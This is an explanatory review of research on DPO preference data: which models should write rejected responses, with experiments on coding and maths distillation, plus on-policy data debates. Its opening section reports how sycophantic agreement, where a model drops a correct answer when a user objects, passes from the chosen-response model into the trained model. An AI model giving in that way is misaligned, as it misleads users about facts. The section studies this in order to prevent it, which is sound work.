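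### A habit that does not appear in the pairs

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the Olmo 3 data passes on sycophantic agreement, which no formatting check would catch. The researchers asked models factual questions, objected to their correct answers and counted how often they switched to a wrong one. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses in the size-based pairs, switched 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones.

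DPO on the full dataset raised the trained model's rate from 12% to 32%. Size-based pairs alone raised it to 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%, so the direction of the preference caused the change. Judged pairs alone and SFT on the chosen responses each produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

The data contained almost no examples of the behaviour. Only 11 conversations in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. The chosen responses did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones did (5.9% versus 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce the problem.

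The two models' own rates of sycophancy predicted the trained model's rate much better. Across 15 models trained on different two-model sets, the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen model's rate to the rejected model's explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. A developer can measure the two models' rates before generating any pairs, and the researchers recommend using models with similar levels of sycophancy for the chosen and rejected responses.

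## Changing only the rejected responses

Replacing one model's responses with another's usually changes several things, including the quality of the responses, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, and the habits that predict which response is labelled as preferred. Cai and colleagues kept the prompts, the chosen responses and the starting model the same and changed only which model wrote the rejected responses. They found that models learned less from their own mistakes than from those of much smaller models.

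### Testing the case for a model's own mistakes

The experiment concerns distillation, in which developers train a model on responses from a stronger one, the teacher. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a two-stage method in *SODA*. First, SFT trains the model on the teacher's responses. Then DPO uses the teacher's response as the chosen one and a response the model wrote before SFT as the rejected one. They argue that rejected responses must come from the model itself so that DPO suppresses mistakes the model really makes, rather than wasting effort on bad text it would never write.

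Cai and colleagues used the same two stages to test that argument on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. For code, each model first learned from 75,752 GPT-4o solutions that had passed their tests. DPO then used 24,248 other problems, each with a GPT-4o solution that passed every test and a rejected solution that failed at least one. For mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher and a program checked the final answers.

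They tried two kinds of "own" mistakes, some written by the original model, as in SODA, and others by the fine-tuned model that DPO starts from. They compared these with mistakes from smaller off-the-shelf models, all from the Qwen2.5 family. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions on 5,000 new coding problems, averaged over four sampled attempts at each.

| Trained model | After first SFT | More SFT, on chosen responses | DPO, smaller models' mistakes | DPO, original model's mistakes | DPO, fine-tuned model's mistakes |
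|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 57.4 to 58.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 61.6 to 62.6 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 64.7 to 65.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 66.7 to 67.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 |

In all 18 combinations of a trained model and a smaller source model, the smaller model's mistakes worked better as rejected responses than either kind of the trained model's own mistakes. Mistakes from three Llama models also worked better for the three larger Qwen models, so the benefit doesn't depend on both models coming from the same family. The smaller models needed an estimated 0.9% to 50% of the computation that the original model needed to write its own rejected responses.

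The advantage is less uniform on other tests. On four outside coding benchmarks, 16 of the 18 combinations had a higher average than using either kind of the model's own mistakes. On MATH-500, the best smaller source scored higher than the model's own mistakes at every size, by 1.9 points for the 14B model (83.2 against 81.3). But for the 72B model, three of the four smaller Qwen sources scored 91.5 to 91.7, just below the 91.8 from its own mistakes.

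The size of the advantage also depends on how the model generates its answers. After training on the fine-tuned model's mistakes, the 14B model solved 63.3% of the coding problems with greedy decoding but only 58.2% with random sampling. After training on a 3B model's mistakes, it solved 64.3% and 62.6%. At 72B, the greedy scores were almost the same whichever model's mistakes were used. The chance of solving a problem at least once in four attempts also differed little.

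Training the model on its own mistakes therefore seems to have reduced its consistency more than its capability. This may be because pushing down a likely token spreads probability over all the alternatives, including bad ones, as in the four-token softmax example. A developer who uses greedy decoding should expect a smaller gain than the table shows.

### Mixtures, gibberish and scrambled code

To check whether the source of the mistakes caused the difference, Cai and colleagues trained the 14B model on mistakes from its original version and replaced a growing share of them, chosen at random, with mistakes from a 1B Llama model.

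| Share from the 1B model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 59.73% | 61.58% | 62.04% | 62.67% | 63.28% |

The score rose at every step, and replacing the first quarter of the mistakes produced about half of the gain. Scores also rose steadily in two similar tests, one with a 3B source for the 14B model and the other with a 7B source for the 72B model.

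The researchers then tested what made the smaller models' mistakes useful. In one version, they moved each rejected solution to a different problem, changing only the function's name to match and checking that the solution still failed. In another, they also shuffled the solution's tokens, which kept the vocabulary of code but left no working program. The last version replaced each rejected solution with gibberish of the same length.

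| Trained model | More SFT, on chosen responses | Gibberish | Shuffled code | Solutions to other problems | Solutions to the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

Except at 7B, DPO with gibberish as the rejected responses performed barely better than SFT on the chosen responses. DPO also lowered the likelihood of gibberish more than that of any other kind of rejected response, so a large drop in the likelihood of rejected responses doesn't show that a model is learning anything useful.

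Solutions to the wrong problem, used as rejected responses, kept more than half of the benefit over SFT at every size, so much of the benefit can't come from learning why a particular solution fails. Shuffled code beat gibberish by only 0.5 to 0.7 points. A gap that small would be weak evidence at any one size, but it appeared at all four. Cai and colleagues conclude that the typical structure of code is useful in itself. Shuffled code also preserves traits of the smaller model's writing, such as the functions it uses most, so the trained model may partly be learning to write less like that model and more like GPT-4o.

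Gibberish also gave the three smaller trained models better scores than either kind of their own mistakes did, which shows that those mistakes did harm. Avoiding this harm accounts for about 40% to 70% of the smaller sources' advantage over the original model's mistakes. The 72B model is an exception, since it scored slightly higher with its original version's mistakes (65.9) than with gibberish (65.2).

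### Why a near miss leaves little to learn

Cai and colleagues explain these results with their fixed-feature model of DPO, in which training on each pair moves the weights in the direction of the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's features. In their example of code that finds the largest number in a list, let the first feature be 1 for code that looks for the largest number and −1 for code that looks for the smallest. Let the second be 1 for code that never returns a negative number, which is a mistake when every number in the list is negative. The correct solution has features (1, 0).

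| Rejected response | Features | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the smallest number | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Finds the largest, but never returns less than zero | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Gibberish | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Only the near miss leaves the weight on the first feature unchanged. With gibberish, nothing cancels, and the model moves towards the features of the chosen response, much as it would in SFT. This is consistent with the three larger models, where gibberish and SFT score nearly the same.

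How useful a difference is depends on what the model still needs to learn. Suppose that strengthening the first feature by one unit improves the model's results by 1, and weakening the second by one unit improves them by 0.3. The three pairs are then worth 2, 0.3 and 1. If the model already looks for the largest number almost every time, the two values might instead be 0.1 and 1. The pairs would then be worth 0.2, 1 and 0.1, making the near miss the most useful. The account therefore explains how near misses can be poor training data, but it doesn't imply that they always are.

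To compare whole datasets, let $\hat u$ be the direction in which a small change of the weights improves performance fastest. If $\bar\phi_0(x)$ is the average feature list of the rejected responses in a comparison dataset, the advantage of a new set $Q$ is

$$\kappa_Q = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle \hat u,\; \bar\phi_0(x) - \phi(x,y)\rangle\big]$$

where $y$ is a rejected response from $Q$. A positive value means that replacing the old rejected responses with the new ones moves the first training step in a better direction. Mixing two sources gives the corresponding weighted average of their values, which is why the researchers expected performance to rise with the smaller model's share.

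They also prove that, after training with a total step size of $\tau$, the improvement over the comparison dataset is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\,\tau\,\|u\|\,\kappa_Q - E$$

where $\|u\|$ is the rate of improvement along $\hat u$ and the error term $E$ grows with the square of $\tau$. The guarantee is therefore useful only for short training runs. It also can't identify the best source in advance, because no one can observe $\kappa_Q$ directly.

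### Choosing less likely mistakes

A model tends to assign high likelihood to its near misses, so Cai and colleagues used likelihood as a measurable proxy for them. They collected eight candidate solutions per problem from each source and scored them by their likelihood under the fine-tuned 14B model. They then built three datasets, one favouring less likely candidates, one chosen at random and one favouring more likely candidates. They kept a problem only if the three selected solutions passed the same share of tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens. The table gives the trained 14B model's scores and, in brackets, the typical probability of a token in the rejected responses.

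| Source of mistakes | Less likely | Random | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 63.34 (0.50) | 63.08 (0.60) | 62.75 (0.70) |
| Qwen 1.5B | 63.14 (0.61) | 62.39 (0.71) | 61.88 (0.79) |
| Qwen 3B | 63.12 (0.61) | 62.86 (0.70) | 62.66 (0.77) |
| Qwen 7B | 62.10 (0.73) | 62.07 (0.78) | 61.47 (0.83) |
| Qwen 14B (original model) | 59.91 (0.70) | 59.42 (0.77) | 59.46 (0.83) |

Less likely mistakes gave better results than more likely ones for every source. The difference was largest with the 1.5B model (63.14% against 61.88%). The selected solutions matched in length and in tests passed, so neither factor explains the difference.

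But likelihood can't explain most of the gap between training on the 14B model's own mistakes and training on other models' mistakes. The original 14B model's less likely solutions and the 3B model's randomly chosen ones both have a typical token probability of 0.70, yet training gives 59.91% with the 14B model's solutions and 62.86% with the 3B model's. Even the 7B model's more likely solutions, at 0.83, do better than any selection from the 14B model.

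Cai and colleagues report negative correlations between likelihood and performance across sources, from −0.75 to −0.97 depending on the size of the trained model. Each correlation is calculated from only five to eight sources, two of which are always the model's own mistakes, so the correlation may partly reflect some other property of those mistakes.

The strength of the rejected responses' gradients doesn't explain the gap either. The average gradient was weakest for the fine-tuned model's mistakes, as expected, because a model's gradients cancel when averaged over its own unfiltered samples. But the original 14B model's mistakes gave worse results than those of smaller models, even though the strength of their average gradient was within the smaller models' range.

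The fall in the likelihood of chosen responses was also a poor guide to model quality. On 512 fixed pairs, the log-probability of the 14B model's chosen responses fell by 10.2 after training on the 3B model's mistakes and by 6.8 after training on the fine-tuned model's, yet the run with the larger fall produced the better model. A variant of DPO that rebalances the two gradients reduced the fall from 10.2 to 5.9, but the share of coding problems solved with greedy decoding stayed at 64.34%.

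### Quality or similarity?

These results seem to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that the quality of rejected responses had limited influence. The source of the rejected responses changed the 7B model's score by as much as 5.8 points and the 14B model's by 4.5. But most of that range is the difference between using a model's own mistakes and using other models' mistakes. Among the smaller Qwen sources, the best and worst differed by only about 1 point at each trained model size, even though the sources for the largest trained model ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

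Pan and colleagues took all their tiers of responses from existing datasets and other models, so they varied quality within the range where Cai and colleagues also found little effect. The two studies are therefore compatible. How bad a rejected response is may matter little, while its relationship to the trained model matters more.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) gives some further support for the view that rejected responses play a limited role. It separated the two terms of the DPO gradient while training Pythia 2.8B on UltraFeedback and measured whether each moved the model towards the answers it gave at the end of training. The term for chosen responses accounted for most of this movement, and the term for rejected responses had no clear effect. The final answers were not necessarily good, however, so the test does not show whether either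 term improved the model.

Gibberish is worse than any real attempt, but the models learned little from it, so low quality alone doesn't make a rejected response useful. Similarity to the chosen response may be a better explanation, provided that the two still have something in common. The smaller models' mistakes fall between gibberish, which has nothing in common with a correct program, and near misses, which have almost everything in common with one.

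The evidence for this is still indirect. A model that has learned from GPT-4o assigns high likelihood to text like GPT-4o's, so likelihood partly reflects similarity to the chosen responses. But the results for the original 14B model show that likelihood misses something important. The CHES score, which compares the hidden embeddings of the two responses, might capture more. Ranking the same candidates by CHES, while again matching length and tests passed, would test similarity more directly.

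### The earlier case for on-policy responses

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argued for training on a model's own responses in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. In their version of DPO, the current model generates several responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranks them. A higher-ranked response is then used as the chosen response and a lower-ranked one as the rejected response. The model generates new responses as training continues.

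They tested this on artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on response length. When the reward favoured the shortest responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, on-policy DPO learned faster and reached a better result than ordinary DPO. When it favoured responses of about average length, all the methods did similarly well. Fresh samples therefore helped mainly when the best responses were unlikely at the start, because they let the model move towards those responses in stages.

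This is largely an argument about finding good chosen responses. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, recommending repeated sampling so that the data include more high-quality responses. In the distillation experiments, the teacher already supplies correct solutions, so this benefit disappears. Tajwar and colleagues also changed the chosen and rejected responses together, so their results don't show that the rejected responses in particular should be on-policy.

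The two studies conflict over which responses to push down. The title of the 2024 paper recommends "suboptimal, on-policy data", but Cai and colleagues found that a model's own suboptimal responses were the worst rejected responses they tried, except at 72B, where gibberish was worse. The 2024 paper proves that pushing down the rejected response helps to raise the chosen one's likelihood if the inner product of their gradients is zero or negative on average. Near misses are likely to violate that condition, so the proof may not apply to them.

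*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence for the benefit of on-policy rejected responses. Its method leaves the pairs unchanged but gives more weight to those whose responses the current model is likely to write. This raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of a Mistral 7B model from 20.6 with DPO to 24.4, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28.2 to 33.8. Weighting by the rejected response alone kept most of the benefit, while weighting by the chosen response alone usually did worse than ordinary DPO.

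This is the opposite of the selection experiment, where less likely mistakes were better. The results may differ because the two studies covered different ranges of likelihood. Even the least likely coding mistakes had a typical token probability of about 0.5. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models and answer open-ended requests, so some are probably much less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also finds that the squeezing effect is stronger when the rejected response is very unlikely, so giving those pairs less weight could reduce the damage. The best rejected responses may then fall between the model's most likely mistakes and text it would hardly ever write. However, gibberish was presumably the least likely text of all, and it did no visible harm compared with SFT.

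The benefit of on-policy data also varies between models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that on-policy data was 3 times as effective as fixed data for Llama-3 but 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, a chat model based on Mistral 7B. The paper proposes that models first need diverse responses to learn a preference and later benefit more from high-quality ones. Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference and attributed it to Mistral's weaker starting point, since when a model's samples are poor, the chosen responses drawn from them are poor too.

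Even a model's own mistakes stop being on-policy if developers collect them only once, because DPO soon makes them unlikely. The SODA paper acknowledges that these mistakes are most informative early in training. Pan and colleagues improved their results by adding a few on-policy responses, but some of those may have served as chosen rather than rejected responses. In the coding mixtures, by contrast, using the original model's mistakes for a quarter of the pairs lowered the score by about 0.6 points.

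When a teacher or a checker supplies correct responses, as in the coding and mathematics experiments, there is better evidence for using a smaller model as the source of mistakes. When the model has to find its own good responses, a developer could still sample the chosen responses from the current model and the rejected ones from a smaller model. The sibling experiment by Geng and colleagues was a simple version of this and gave a small gain.
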